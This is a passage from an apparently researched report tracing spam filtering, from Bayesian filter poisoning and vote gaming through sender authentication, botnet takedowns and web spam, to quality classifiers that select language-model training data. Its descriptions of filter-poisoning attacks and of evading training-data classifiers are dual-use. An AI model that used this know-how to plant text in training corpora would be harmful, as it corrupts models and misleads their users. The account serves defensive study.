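People in the industry had argued for years about whether poisoning worked, and their opinions tended to match their products. *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (Graham-Cumming, 2006) pointed out that Process Software and Paul Graham, whose filters used Bayesian statistics, said that it didn't, while Postini and Cloudmark, which sold other kinds of filters, said that it did. Graham-Cumming also had a stake in the question, because he wrote the filter POPFile.

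Some of the disagreement arose because people used "poisoning" for any attempt to confuse a filter with extra words, including good-word attacks. Graham-Cumming separated attempts to get spam delivered from attempts to make the filter block legitimate mail. For the second kind, he cited a 2004 experiment by Stern, Mason and Shepherd at Dalhousie University, who added common English words to the spam used for training and testing. The share of blocked messages that were spam fell from 84% to 67% in one test and from 94% to 84% in another.

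Graham-Cumming also tried a new attack, which made spam words look less suspicious. He used a filter that trained on its own verdicts, and sent it spams whose body was a single random eight-letter word. Each one increased the total amount of spam without adding to the count for any real spam word, so those words seemed rarer in spam. He needed 341,700 of these messages to get 101 of his 3,417 real spams delivered. He concluded that poisoning was "real, but either impractical or defeatable".

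Five months later he helped to publish an attack that took far less effort, in *Blinding POPFile via a single-word attack* (Guillion and Graham-Cumming, 2006). The attack worked because POPFile counted every repetition of a word. The word "one" was only slightly more typical of ham than of spam, but adding it 1,000 times to an advertisement for cheap drugs got the advertisement delivered. A user who then marked the message as spam, as POPFile encouraged, would add 1,000 to the spam count for "one".

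They sent three spams that repeated "thanks", "next" and "end" in this way, and POPFile delivered all three. After the user corrected these mistakes, POPFile blocked a friendly note that thanked the recipient for an email and promised to look at it next week. Guillion and Graham-Cumming had chosen the three words to match that note, and capping the number of times a word counts in one message would stop the attack. But the attack shows that training a filter only on its mistakes is not a safe way to keep attack emails out of the training data, because an attacker who can evade the filter can cause those mistakes.

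There is little evidence that spammers used such attacks against personal filters. Mason (2008), one of the Dalhousie researchers, told the SpamBayes mailing list in *interesting paper* that he had not seen spammers use them in the four years since his own report. He still thought RONI might be worth adding. Skoll (2004) had found in *Random Word Spam* that the random words in spam were so odd that his filter learned to recognise them.

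In Sunbelt Blog's *What is the effect of Bayesian poisoning?*, Alex Eckelberry says the Bayesian component of iHateSpam, a spam filter his company made, got "corrupted" after a while and had to be reset. The company suspected poisoning. That may be right, but spammers were already adding random words to get their messages delivered, and a filter that trained on those messages could have gone wrong without anyone trying to poison it.

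### Voting spam out of the spam folder

The evidence is much stronger for attacks on the shared filters of the big email providers. Nelson and colleagues had assumed that attack emails would always be labelled as spam, and noted that an attacker who could get them labelled as ham might do more harm. This is difficult with a personal filter, because the victim does the labelling, but easier with a shared one. *Collaborative spam filtering with the hashing trick* (Attenberg, Weinberger and colleagues, 2009) describes how services such as Yahoo Mail and Gmail train on the "spam" and "not spam" reports of all their users, and anyone with an account can send reports.

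Most people rarely report spam, which presumably gives fake reports more influence. Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen of Google warned in *The War Against Spam* that if most recipients failed to report a new kind of spam, the filter could train on it as legitimate mail. They also wrote that spammers were creating thousands of accounts.

By 2011 spammers were using hijacked accounts to report their own spam as "not spam". This let them keep sending from the same network addresses for longer. Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues (2011), in *Spam or ham?*, call this vote gaming. They studied four months of votes at a large webmail provider and developed a way to detect these accounts. Their method identified 1.1 million accounts that spammers might have hijacked, with a false positive rate of 0.17%.

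Gmail faced the same kind of attack. Bursztein (2018), in *Attacks against machine learning*, says Google regularly saw some of the most advanced spammer groups report huge amounts of spam as "not spam". There were at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. Bursztein does not say whether any got more spam delivered.

He recommends three precautions:

- Limit how much of the training data can come from any small group of users or network addresses.
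- Run each new classifier alongside the old one on the same traffic, and look for large changes before switching over.
- Keep a carefully chosen set of attacks and normal messages that every new classifier has to get right.

The last of these resembles RONI but tests a whole round of training at once. Like RONI, it probably can't detect harm to kinds of mail that are missing from the test set.

Attackers can also report legitimate content as abusive. Bursztein found a black-market post about using Google to "take out" a competitor, and advises companies never to penalise anyone based on user reports alone.

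### Retraining from clean mail

A poisoned personal filter is easy to replace. According to the SpamBayes FAQ (2009), a new filter gets most messages right after training on about 20 spams and 20 hams, and users with a corrupted database should retrain from scratch. They would need to leave out any attack emails, or the new filter would learn the same mistakes. Retraining could be a nuisance for people who got a lot of spam. *Training on unusual ham* (Goodman, 2006) quotes a user who complained that starting again was fine only if you could limit your spam to a trickle while the filter learned.

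Someone also has to notice that the filter needs retraining. Users would quickly notice a dictionary attack that hid a third of their legitimate mail. If fake "not spam" votes succeeded, spam would appear in people's inboxes, and some users would report it. A focused attack is much harder to spot, especially since, as Taylor and colleagues found, many Gmail users hardly ever looked in their spam folders. A buyer who wasn't expecting a particular bid would have no reason to look for it there unless the bidder phoned to ask whether it had arrived.

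## How email providers moved from judging text to judging senders

A spammer can reword a message for almost nothing, but replacing the computer that sends it, the domain it comes from or the bank that takes the customers' money costs more. Email providers came to rely heavily on who had sent a message, while researchers, network companies and card companies targeted the business behind it.

### How fast text rules went out of date

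In *Exploring the Spam Arms Race to Characterize Spam Evolution* (2010), Guerra, Guedes and colleagues ran each of six SpamAssassin releases, dating from 2002 to 2009, on 2.2 million spam messages that trap addresses had collected between 1998 and 2010. SpamAssassin is the free filter that Cutwail's customers used to test their templates. Old copies of the blocklists were not always available, so the researchers switched off every rule that consulted a blocklist and kept the rules about the message itself.

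Each release except the oldest did best on spam from the year before it came out. The January 2007 release was the best of the six on more than 65% of the spam from 2006, but on less than 30% of the spam from 2007.

Many tricks nearly disappeared after SpamAssassin added a rule against them. Subject lines entirely in capitals fell from 13% of spam to 1%, and malformed Outlook message IDs fell from 23% to 1%. The rules probably didn't cause all of the decline, because developers tend to write a rule when a trick is at its most common and would become rarer anyway.

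Other tricks became more common after detection. Guerra and colleagues list ten, five of which concern how the sending computer identifies itself to the mail server. In one, the computer gives a name made up of its own numeric address, as a home computer might. This trick rose from 2% of spam to 9%, which fits the spread of botnets such as Cutwail, which are networks of hijacked computers. A spammer can fix a subject line in seconds, but making thousands of infected home computers look like proper mail servers is presumably harder.

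In 2010, about a fifth of spam was still the "classical" kind that even older releases of the filter mostly caught. The researchers also suspected that some spammers were returning to tactics from 2006 because the newest release no longer detected them well. The spammer in Dalvi and colleagues' simulated game had done the same.

### Blocklists and reputation

Blocklists of network addresses don't depend on a message's wording. Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008), in *Spamalytics*, observed one widely used blocklist, the Composite Blocking List, from inside a botnet called Storm. They ran eight of the relay machines that passed orders from Storm's operators to the infected computers, so they could see when a computer received orders to send spam and when it appeared on the list.

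Of 40,864 computers that reported back on their deliveries, 81% appeared on the list. Most of those were already on it when the researchers first saw them receive orders, and the median time to listing for the rest was 1.5 hours. Most of the domains that Storm targeted accepted a smaller share of a computer's spam after the computer was listed, although filters that had learned to recognise the spam's content could also explain this. Many small domains seemed to have no effective defence.

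Taylor and colleagues describe a system Gmail built that is more gradual than the yes or no of a blocklist. It counts how much spam and how much legitimate mail comes from each network address and domain, and turns the counts into a reputation score. Mail from a source with a very low score goes straight to spam, and for everything else the score is one input among many. The counts come from users' reports and Gmail's own automatic classification, so the text filters help decide which senders have a bad reputation.

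Spammers responded by opening accounts at free email services, whose domains receivers trusted. The services used picture puzzles to stop automated sign-ups, so spammers got people to solve them. Some of these people were paid, and others were trying to reach some other website and didn't know they were helping spammers.

### What authentication proves

A domain's reputation is useful only if the mail really comes from that domain. Email originally let anyone put any address in the "From" line, so a fraudster could send a message that appeared to come from bank.example. Three standards now deal with this problem.

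**SPF** (Sender Policy Framework) lets the bank publish a list of servers allowed to send its mail. The receiving server looks up the list for the domain in the message's return address and checks whether the connecting machine is on it. The reader normally doesn't see the return address, so the fraudster can put their own domain there, pass SPF, and still show the bank's name in the "From" line. SPF also has trouble with forwarding. According to ACM Queue, a computing magazine, mail that reaches someone through an alumni address seems to come from the forwarding service, regardless of who sent it.

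DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail) adds a digital signature to an email, which the receiver checks against a public key that the signing domain publishes. A valid signature proves that the domain signed the message and that nobody has since changed the signed parts. The signature usually survives forwarding. But DKIM doesn't require the signing domain to match the "From" line, so a fraudster can sign with their own domain.

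**DMARC** (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance) closes this gap. A message passes DMARC only if it passes SPF or DKIM for a domain that matches the one in the "From" line. The bank can ask receivers to quarantine or reject messages that fail. But the fraudster can still register bank-example.example, set up all three standards and pass every check.

Authentication shows which domain is responsible for a message, but not whether anyone wants it. People often presented this as a flaw, since spammers could authenticate too. eWeek argued that spammers who did so were "playing right into our hands", because a receiver could then look up their reputation. In *Meng's White Paper on Sender Authentication Deployment*, Wong advised spammers to publish SPF records, stop forging other people's domains and buy their own. By 2006 Gmail was combining authentication with reputation.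 Taylor (2006), in *Sender Reputation in a Large Webmail Service*, describes classifying authenticated domains as spammy or not according to their track record.

A new domain has no sending history, which gives spammers a reason to keep buying new ones. Receivers can treat unknown domains with suspicion, but this also hurts honest newcomers.

### Switching off McColo

On 11 November 2008, two network companies disconnected McColo, a Californian hosting company, after seeing the results of a Washington Post investigation into its customers. Those customers included the controllers of six major botnets (Clayton 2009, *How much did shutting down McColo help?*). The infected computers in the botnets were still running, but nobody could send them orders.

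Spamhaus, which runs several large blocklists, saw attempts to deliver spam fall by about 60% after McColo went offline. When McColo got back online for a few hours through another network, Telia, its botnets began sending spam again until Telia cut it off. This is unusually clear evidence that the shutdown caused the fall.

Other organisations reported falls in spam of 5% to 90%. Spamhaus thought the lowest figures probably came from places that counted spam only after their blocklists had removed some of it. Clayton found a similar effect in the records of a British internet provider with about 150,000 customers. The provider rejected some mail before it reached the content filter, using blocklists and other checks on the sender, the recipient or the connection. Spam stopped by a blocklist fell by a larger percentage than spam overall. Rejected mail to addresses that didn't exist fell from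 as many as 900,000 messages a day to about 50,000. The shutdown had removed much of the spam that was easiest to stop, so people who already had good blocklists noticed less of a difference.

The effect lasted about four months. Virus Bulletin's *Spam levels recover* (2009) cites Google figures showing that spam volume was back at its old level in the second half of March 2009. MessageLabs, a security company, put the recovery in February, according to eWeek. Google thought that spammers were also changing their methods so that a single shutdown could not hurt them as much again.

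### 28 sales from 350 million messages

Spammers rebuild because spam is profitable, but the margins can be thin. Kanich and colleagues also used their position inside Storm to measure how many people bought anything. They changed the links in some of Storm's pharmacy spam to lead to a harmless copy of the pharmacy's website. The copy showed an error at checkout, so its "sales" are attempts to buy. The table shows the results for 26 days in March and April 2008.

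| Stage | Number | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Messages that Storm tried to send | 347,590,389 | 100% |
| Accepted by a mail server (estimate) | 82,700,000 | 23.8% |
| Visits to the site | 10,522 | 0.003% |
| Attempted purchases | 28 | 0.000008% |

The 28 orders came to $2,731.88, or about $98 each. Storm sent 12.4 million messages for every order. Hiring someone to send a million messages reportedly cost a little under $80, so finding one buyer would have cost nearly $1,000. A spammer who kept half of the order, as was common in this business, would have earned about $49. Hired delivery would have had to cost about one-twentieth as much for the spammer to break even. Kanich and colleagues concluded that Storm's operators were probably sending the pharmacy spam for themselves, and so paid for programmers and equipment but not for each message.

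The researchers' machines handled only about 1.5% of Storm's network. Scaling up suggests that the whole campaign brought in around $9,500 on each day it was active, or about $3.5 million if it ran all year. This estimate rests on 28 orders from one campaign, and the researchers warned against using their conversion rate elsewhere. In later slides, Savage (2013), who worked on the study, gave a breakdown of 70.8% direct costs, 12.8% indirect costs and 16.3% profit.

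With margins like these, even an imperfect filter can hurt a spammer. Blocking half of the messages that would have reached readers roughly halves the spammer's income, while the cost of sending stays the same. The spammer can make up the loss by sending twice as many messages, which helps explain why volume rose as filters improved.

### The banks behind the spam

In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues asked which part of the spam business would be hardest to replace. They collected nearly a billion web addresses from three months of spam in 2010, grouped the sites by the sales programme behind them, and placed more than 100 orders for medicines, replica luxury goods and software. Many spammers worked on commission for these programmes, which ran the shops and took the payments.

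The table gives the largest supplier of each resource and what a replacement cost. The shares are approximate and reflect the volume of spam advertising each site.

| Resource | Largest supplier | Share | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain name | NauNet, Russia | Almost 40% | Often under $1 when bought in bulk |
| Web hosting | Evolva Telecom, Romania | Over 10% | From $30 a month |
| Bank to accept card payments | Azerigazbank, Azerbaijan | Over 60% | Days or weeks to open an account |

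Levchenko and colleagues found that three banks handled payments for over 95% of the spam-advertised goods in their study. They could not buy from every site, so they assumed that sites in the same programme used the same bank, which nearly all of their test purchases confirmed. They proposed that American banks refuse certain card payments to the few banks involved. A few undercover purchases could keep the list of those banks up to date faster than sellers could find new banks.

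The finding covers only spam that sells something by card. In *95% of spam monetized through three banks* (2011), Virus Bulletin noted that a significant part of spam doesn't directly sell goods, and doubted reports that closing the accounts would end spam.

Card companies and brand owners began to target these accounts. In *Priceless*, McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012) followed 40 sales programmes over two years and learned which accounts had drawn complaints. Whenever an account stopped appearing in their purchases, they checked what happened on their next order from the same programme.

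| | Medicines: no complaint | Medicines: complaint | Software: no complaint | Software: complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts that disappeared | 141 | 32 | 44 | 16 |
| Next order went through the same bank | 35% | 9% | 41% | 13% |
| Next order went through another bank | 47% | 78% | 41% | 50% |
| No further order succeeded | 18% | 13% | 18% | 38% |

Complaints pushed sellers of medicines to other banks but did not make them more likely to stop selling. Sellers of pirated software did much worse. Brand owners pursued every software programme and each new account it opened, and in late 2011 a member of a Russian-language forum wrote that all the programmes had closed. The numbers are small, but the forum posts, including a pharmacy spammer's complaint that "Visa is burning us with napalm", are consistent with them.

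Changing banks was also expensive. Banks commonly held back 10% of a risky seller's income for three to six months, and a seller who lost an account could lose that money. Some pharmacies tried to keep out undercover buyers by phoning customers or asking for a copy of their driving licence. One spammer said only about 10% of his orders went through after his programme began asking for photo ID. According to McCoy (2016), payment processors were by then sharing blacklists of suspected test buyers.

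These studies measured sales and payments, so they can't show how much less spam arrived in people's inboxes.

### Rules for bulk senders

In October 2023 Google announced rules for anyone who sends more than 5,000 messages a day to Gmail addresses, and Yahoo introduced similar ones. TechRadar's *Gmail might finally stop filling your inbox with spam now* reported that from February 2024 these bulk senders would have to authenticate their mail, make it easy to unsubscribe and stay below a limit on spam complaints. Emma's *the deliverability download* gives that limit as 0.3% of messages. Senders had until June 2024 to add a one-click unsubscribe button to promotional mail, and they must act on unsubscribe requests within two days. Google enforced the rules gradually, and senders who break them get error codes that explain what went wrong.

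Google's *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox* reports that an earlier requirement for all mail to have some form of authentication had already cut the unauthenticated messages Gmail users receive by 75%. After the 2024 rules, Google reported a further fall of 65%, and 265 billion fewer unauthenticated messages during 2024. It also said that 50% more bulk senders had started to follow its recommended security practices. These later figures are Google's own measurements, cited in *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter* by Valimail, which sells authentication services.

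Unauthenticated mail can fall without spam falling. Some of the drop must come from honest companies fixing their settings, and some may come from spammers learning to authenticate. The complaint limit targets spam more directly, because it applies even to senders who pass the technical checks.

In October 2023, Google repeated its claim that Gmail blocks more than 99.9% of spam, and said this came to nearly 15 billion unwanted emails a day (SiliconANGLE, 2023). If the rate were exactly 99.9%, about 15 million unwanted emails would still get through each day. Google had given the same percentage in 2019, so we can't tell from it whether filtering improved in between. The rate also depends on Google's estimate of how much spam it missed.

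In 2008, Kanich and colleagues ran a small outside test of spam filters by having the Storm botnet send its spam to test accounts. About one in 15,000 of the pharmacy messages reached a Gmail inbox and one in 58,000 reached a Yahoo inbox, while none reached Hotmail. A commercial filter at their university let through about one in 760. The test covered one campaign from a botnet that defenders already knew well, so it probably overstates how well the filters usually worked.

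### Which defence deserves the credit

At the British provider that Clayton studied, the early checks removed between 32% and 56% of spam before McColo's shutdown, leaving the rest to the content filter. Those percentages don't measure how much each defence contributed, because they credit the early checks with any spam that the content filter would have caught anyway. In the Storm test, Hotmail rejected most of the spam when the botnet tried to deliver it, while Gmail accepted much of it and then moved it to the spam folder. Users of both services saw almost none.

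The low acceptance rate in the Storm experiment has the same problem. Mail servers refused about three quarters of the messages, but some of those went to addresses that didn't exist, and nobody counted how many failed because of blocklists.

Sender checks and text filters also depend on each other. Gmail's reputation scores use the verdicts of its other filters, which in turn use the scores. To separate their effects, a provider would have to run the same mail through its system with one part switched off at a time and allow for spammers changing their behaviour in response, which none of these studies did.

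The evidence supports a rough ranking of the measures by how long they lasted. Individual text rules lost much of their value within a year or two. Taking McColo offline worked immediately, but only for a few months. Blocklists and reputation kept working because receivers updated them continually, and because a spammer who lost an address had to find another. The attack on payments did the most lasting damage, but only to one kind of seller and only where brand owners kept up the pressure.

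The sender matters more when spammers can easily reword their messages. The Storm botnet already used templates to give each recipient a slightly different message. Language models can vary the whole text and write it well, which removes clues such as repeated phrases and clumsy English. The message still has to come from an address and a domain, and a provider can check the history of both.

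## Spam written for search engines

Email spam has to get past a filter and then persuade a person. Web spam is aimed at the software that ranks search results. A high-ranking page gets visitors, who bring money, so people were writing pages mainly for that software long before language models existed.

The simplest method is keyword stuffing. *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank* (Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen, 2004) describes a pornography site that adds thousands of unrelated keywords to its home page, in colours that make them invisible to visitors, so that it appears in searches on other subjects. Search engines also gave extra weight to words in web addresses, so spammers registered names like "buy-canon-rebel-300d-lens-case". Content farms put in more effort, publishing huge numbers of cheap but readable articles on whatever people were searching for.

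### Link farms and comment spam

Search engines also look at links. PageRank, the score that Google's founders developed, treats a link as a vote for the page it leads to. Each page divides its own score equally among the pages it links to, so a link from an important page is worth more. In a web of *N* pages, with the usual settings,

score of a page = 0.85 × (sum of the shares it receives) + 0.15/*N*

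The last term gives every page a small score even if nobody links to it, and link farms exploit this. Suppose a spammer creates 1,000 bogus pages, each with a single link to a target page. Each bogus page scores 0.15/*N* and passes on 85% of that, so together they add about 127/*N* to the target's score, compared with an average page's total score of about 1/*N*.

Spammers can also get links from real sites by posting them in blog comments and on message boards. In 2005 Google, Yahoo and MSN Search began to support "nofollow", a tag for links that search engines should not count when ranking pages. Blogs could add it automatically to every link that a visitor posted. The same year, Mishne, Carmel and Lempel proposed a filter that compared the words of a comment with those of the blog post and the linked page, since an advertisement for pills shares few words with a post about gardening. Nofollow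 removed the ranking benefit but left the comment on the page, where people could still click the link and a crawler could still collect the text for a training corpus.

### Spreading trust from 178 sites

Gyöngyi and colleagues based TrustRank on the observation that good pages seldom link to bad ones. It works like PageRank, but gives the small automatic score only to sites that a person has checked. Trust then spreads from those sites along their links. A trusted site that links to ten others passes 8.5% of its own score to each. A link farm with no links from outside gets no score, however many pages it has.

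They tested this on 31 million sites from the index of the search engine AltaVista. To choose which sites to check, they looked for those whose links led to many others. Spam was common even among the top 25,000, partly because spammers had copied an entire web directory to attract links. They removed sites that no major directory listed, which left about 7,900. Gyöngyi, who had watched a search company's spam experts at work, inspected the top 1,250 and kept only 178. Each had to be run by an identifiable organisation, such as a university or a company, because such sites were less likely to deteriorate.

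For the test, the researchers sorted all the sites by PageRank and divided them into 20 groups with equal total scores, which put just 86 sites in the top group. They then inspected 50 sites from each group. Of the 748 sites they could use, 135 were spam. Spam made up nearly 20% of the usable sites in the second-highest group and about half in the ninth and tenth. When they regrouped the sites by TrustRank, the top five groups contained virtually no spam.

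TrustRank was much less useful lower in the rankings. More than 13 million of the sites had no links from any other site, so they all scored zero, whether they were good or bad. A home baker's sourdough blog could easily be one of them. Spammers could also gain trust by deception. Besides posting links on message boards, they set up what Gyöngyi and colleagues call honey pots, which are pages that combine useful content, such as copies of Unix manuals, with hidden links to spam. People who linked to the manuals also passed trust to the spam.

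### Detecting spam from the text

Other researchers looked for signs of spam on the page itself. In *Spam, Damn Spam, and Statistics* (2004), Fetterly, Manasse and Najork found that machine-generated pages often differed statistically from the rest of the web. The signs included long host names full of hyphens and digits, and sites whose pages all had about the same number of words.

The three then joined a fourth researcher to study the words on web pages. For *Detecting Spam Web Pages through Content Analysis*, Ntoulas, Najork and colleagues (2006) hand-labelled 17,168 English pages from a crawl by Microsoft's MSN Search and judged 13.8% to be spam, although the crawler had already avoided some spam. In separate samples, about 70% of .biz pages were spam, and no .edu pages were.

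Some of the signs they found were simple:

- Pages with titles of 24 words or more were more likely to be spam than not.
- Half of the pages with an average word length of eight letters were spam, because spammers ran words together ("freepictures") to catch people who left out the space in a search.
- A typical page shrank to about half its size when compressed. Of those that shrank to a quarter or less, 70% were spam, because repeated text compresses well.

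The researchers also measured how many common words a page used and how likely its three-word sequences were in ordinary English. Text made by picking words at random from a dictionary scored low on both.

The best single measure, compression, caught only 28% of the spam. A set of decision trees that used all the measures caught 86% and wrongly flagged 199 of the 14,804 good pages, or 1.3%.

The rules that DeepMind and Hugging Face later wrote for training data measure some of the same things, including repeated text and common words. Ntoulas and colleagues had already pointed out that a spammer could beat the common-word test by adding common words to nonsense. They thought beating all the tests at once would be harder, but expected to have to keep changing the tests. They thought an imperfect filter would be enough if it had "a rate of detection that alters the economic balance" for spammers.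 Content farms were harder to catch this way, because articles by paid writers have normal titles and grammar.

### An email filter on half a billion pages

*Efficient and Effective Spam Filtering and Re-ranking for Large Web Datasets* (Cormack, Smucker and Clarke, 2010) is the closest thing to a direct transfer from email spam to a web-scale corpus. It used a method from one of the best filters in a 2007 email spam competition to score all 503,903,810 English pages in ClueWeb09, a research crawl from early 2009.

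Cormack and colleagues studied spam in ClueWeb09 because research groups had just used the collection in TREC, an annual evaluation of search methods, with poor results. Entries that searched all the English pages averaged only 2.5 relevant pages in their top ten, while those that searched a subset of about 50 million averaged 3.8, even though larger collections usually give better results because they contain more good pages. When Cormack and colleagues inspected results from their own systems on the full collection, 81% of the pages in one sample and 63% in another were spam.

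Their filter ignores links and does not even split a page into words. It takes the first 35,000 bytes, including the HTML code, and notes which sequences of four characters occur. For example, "cheap pills" contains "chea", "heap", "eap " and so on. Each sequence has a weight, and the page's score is the sum of the weights:

score = log(probability of spam ÷ probability of not spam)

During training, the filter computes this probability for each labelled page, then adjusts the weight of every sequence on the page. If the page is spam, the filter raises each weight by 0.002 × (1 − probability of spam). If the page is good, it lowers each weight by 0.002 × the probability of spam. The weights therefore change most after a confident mistake and barely change after a confident correct answer. One pass through the training pages is enough. Reading and scoring the whole collection took about 48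 hours on an ordinary PC.

Cormack and colleagues tried three sets of training labels and a combination of all three. The last column of the table gives the probability that the filter scores a random spam page above a random good one; random guessing would give 0.5. The test pages came from different searches, and different people had judged them.

| Training labels | Spam pages | Good pages | Result |
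|---|---|---|---|
| British sites from 2006, already labelled for other research | 767 | 7,474 | 0.94 |
| Results of popular searches, with no human checking | About 10,000 | 10,000 | 0.88 |
| Search results from ClueWeb09, judged by hand in 2 hours 20 minutes | 612 | 144 | 0.92 |
| Average of the three filters' scores | – | – | 0.95 |

To get labels without human checking, the researchers ran the 1,000 most popular web searches of 2008, starting with "britney spears", on ClueWeb09 and labelled the top ten results for each as spam. Some of those pages must have been legitimate, but spammers target popular searches, and the researchers' basic search method returned so much spam that the filter could tolerate the mislabelled pages. For examples of legitimate pages, they used those listed in the Open Directory, a web directory edited by volunteers.

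Cormack and colleagues then took the 37 TREC entries that had searched the full collection and removed the 70% of pages with the worst combined scores. The average number of relevant pages in the top ten rose from 2.5 to about 4.2. Of the 37 entries, 36 improved, and the one that got worse consisted entirely of Wikipedia pages, so it had no spam to remove. One of the team's own entries, a basic word-matching method, went from the worst of all to better than the best unfiltered entry. The new figures are estimates, because the TREC judges hadn't rated every page that moved up, but three other ways of estimating them led to the same conclusion.

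The best cut-off depended on the collection. For the 50-million-page subset, which contained less spam, removing half the pages worked better than removing 70%.

Cormack and colleagues defined spam broadly, to include junk unlikely to be relevant to any search that might find it. That is close to what a corpus builder wants to remove. They doubted that the filter succeeded by recognising some other aspect of quality, but asked "what is the harm?" if it did.

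This result is strong evidence that a computationally light filter trained on a few thousand examples can clean up a huge crawl, but weak evidence about what would happen if spammers fought back. The spammers wrote their pages to fool search engines before this filter existed, and archived pages cannot change in response. The filter is also a linear classifier, like the ones that Lowd and Meek beat by adding good words to spam, and Cormack and colleagues printed its complete code in their paper. In 2005, the organisers of AIRWeb, a workshop on web spam, had asked whether "open" algorithms could work against adversaries. A corpus builder who applies a new filter to old crawls has the same advantage as Cormack and colleagues, but loses it on pages written after the filter becomes known.

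### Google's changing rules

Google's best-known response to content farms was Panda, a change to its ranking system in February 2011. Panda lowered the rankings of whole sites that had a lot of thin or copied text, and Google said it noticeably affected 11.8% of American searches. Judging whole sites made it harder for a content farm to profit from a few good articles among thousands of bad ones, though a good article on a poor site could also drop in the results.

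Language models then made readable text much cheaper to produce. In March 2024 Google introduced a policy against "scaled content abuse", meaning the production of many pages mainly to manipulate rankings and not to help readers. An earlier rule covered automatically generated text. The new one applies whether people, software or both wrote the pages, so Google has to judge what the pages are for but not who wrote them. Google later said that, by its own measure, the policy and ranking changes made at the same time had cut low-quality, unoriginal content in its results by 45%.

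Two other policies from 2024 target spam that exploits an established site's reputation. One covers people who buy the lapsed domain of a respected site and fill it with junk. The other covers "parasite SEO" (search engine optimisation), in which an outside company publishes pages on a well-known site to benefit from its ranking, such as a page of discount codes on a newspaper's website. Email spammers had used a similar tactic when they opened accounts at free email services that receivers trusted.

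Google's parasite SEO policy led to a dispute with publishers, and in November 2025 the European Commission opened an investigation. Google called the investigation "misguided" in *Defending Search users from “Parasite SEO” spam* and noted that a German court had dismissed a similar claim. A site's reputation is hard to use fairly when the site contains both good journalism and rented-out advertising.

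### Have search results got worse?

Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues (2024), in *Is Google Getting Worse?*, tried to replace anecdotes with measurements. They collected the top 20 results for 7,392 searches of the form "best headphones" or "best anvils" from Bing, DuckDuckGo and Startpage, which shows Google's results. They first ran the searches in August 2022, then repeated them about every two weeks from October 2022 to September 2023.

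Most of the product reviews in the search results contained affiliate links, which pay a site when a reader clicks through to a shop or buys something, though only a small share of product reviews on the web use them. A basic search engine that matched words in a fixed collection of web pages returned reviews with these links much less often. Pages that ranked higher tended to have more affiliate links and simpler, more repetitive text. The researchers warned that these patterns, which are averages over millions of results, could not predict the rank of a single page.

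Google made eleven substantial updates to its ranking during the study, but they helped only for a while. Slashdot quotes the researchers describing "repeated patterns of review spam entering and leaving the results".

Some headlines reported that Google had got worse. Search Engine Roundtable (2024) pointed out that the paper also reported somewhat less affiliate spam in Google's results than at the start of the experiment, though text quality had fallen in all three search engines. A study that began in 2022 can't show whether search was better in 2012, and this one covered product reviews, which probably attract more spam than most subjects. It does show that spammers were still getting pages into the results after two decades of countermeasures.

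### PageRank as a filter for training data

Links helped search engines find good pages, so they might also help corpus builders choose training text. Li and colleagues tested this in DataComp-LM. They took PageRank scores for whole websites from Common Crawl and applied them to pages that had already passed a set of heuristic filters. They then trained language models with 1.4 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) on different selections of those pages. The table shows average scores on 22 tasks, where 0 is random guessing and 100 is perfect.

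| Training pages | Score |
|---|---|
| No further selection | 27.5 |
| Top 20% by PageRank | 26.1 |
| Best pages according to a text classifier | 30.2 |

Choosing training data from well-linked sites made the model slightly worse, while choosing it with a simple classifier that looked only at words and word pairs made the model clearly better. In a related test, Li and colleagues divided the pages into fifths by PageRank and trained a model on each. The five models scored between 26.1 and 27.3, and a model trained on a random sample of all the pages scored 27.8. The differences between the fifths may be noise, since the team could do little to measure how results vary between training runs, but there is no sign that better-linked sites made better training data.

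One likely reason is that a site can attract links even if it has little worth reading. Gyöngyi and colleagues found that 13 of the well-linked sites they inspected were targets for banner advertisements, with no useful content and many automatic links. A score for a whole site also can't separate its good pages from its bad ones.

Li and colleagues tested ordinary PageRank, without hand-checked sites like TrustRank's, and measured the models' benchmark performance. Nobody in their experiment was planting pages to get past the classifier. Attackers can change the words on a page far more easily than they can get links from established sites, so link scores might still help keep out planted text, even though they are a poor guide to which honest pages are worth training on.

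## Quality classifiers in training pipelines and how they fail

The text classifier that beat PageRank in Li and colleagues' experiment learned from examples of good and ordinary writing. The FineWeb-Edu classifier learned to predict the ratings that a much larger language model gave to web pages. Both classifiers raised benchmark scores, and other researchers have since tested what the classifiers let through and discard.

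### Two ways to build a classifier

Li and colleagues trained their classifier for DataComp-LM (DCLM) on about 400,000 documents. Half were examples of good text. Some came from OpenHermes 2.5, a public collection of machine-written instructions and answers, and the rest were high-scoring posts from r/ExplainLikeImFive (ELI5), a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The other half were random pages from RefinedWeb, a web corpus cleaned with heuristic filters and deduplication.

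The classifier runs on fastText, a fast program that in effect gives a weight to every word and every pair of neighbouring words. A document's score depends on the average weight. Li and colleagues kept the highest-scoring 10% of documents. They also tried other good examples and looser thresholds, and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on each selection. The table shows each model's average score on 22 tasks, where 0 is random guessing, and its score on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions where guessing gets about 25%.

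| Good examples | Share kept | Average score | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes and ELI5 | 10% | 41.0 | 29.2% |
| OpenHermes and ELI5 | 15% | 39.8 | 27.2% |
| OpenHermes and ELI5 | 20% | 38.7 | 24.2% |
| Wikipedia, OpenWebText2 and books | 10% | 37.5 | 24.4% |
| Wikipedia | 10% | 35.7 | 27.0% |
| OpenWebText2 (pages linked from Reddit) | 10% | 34.7 | 25.0% |

The MMLU scores are all close to chance, so the average is a better measure. A model of the same size trained on RefinedWeb, with no classifier, averaged 36.9. This suggests that a classifier with badly chosen examples can be worse than none. In a longer run, a 7-billion-parameter model trained mostly on the best classifier's selection reached 63.7% on MMLU, close to the 66.2% of Meta's Llama 3 8B, which took 6.6 times as much computing to train.

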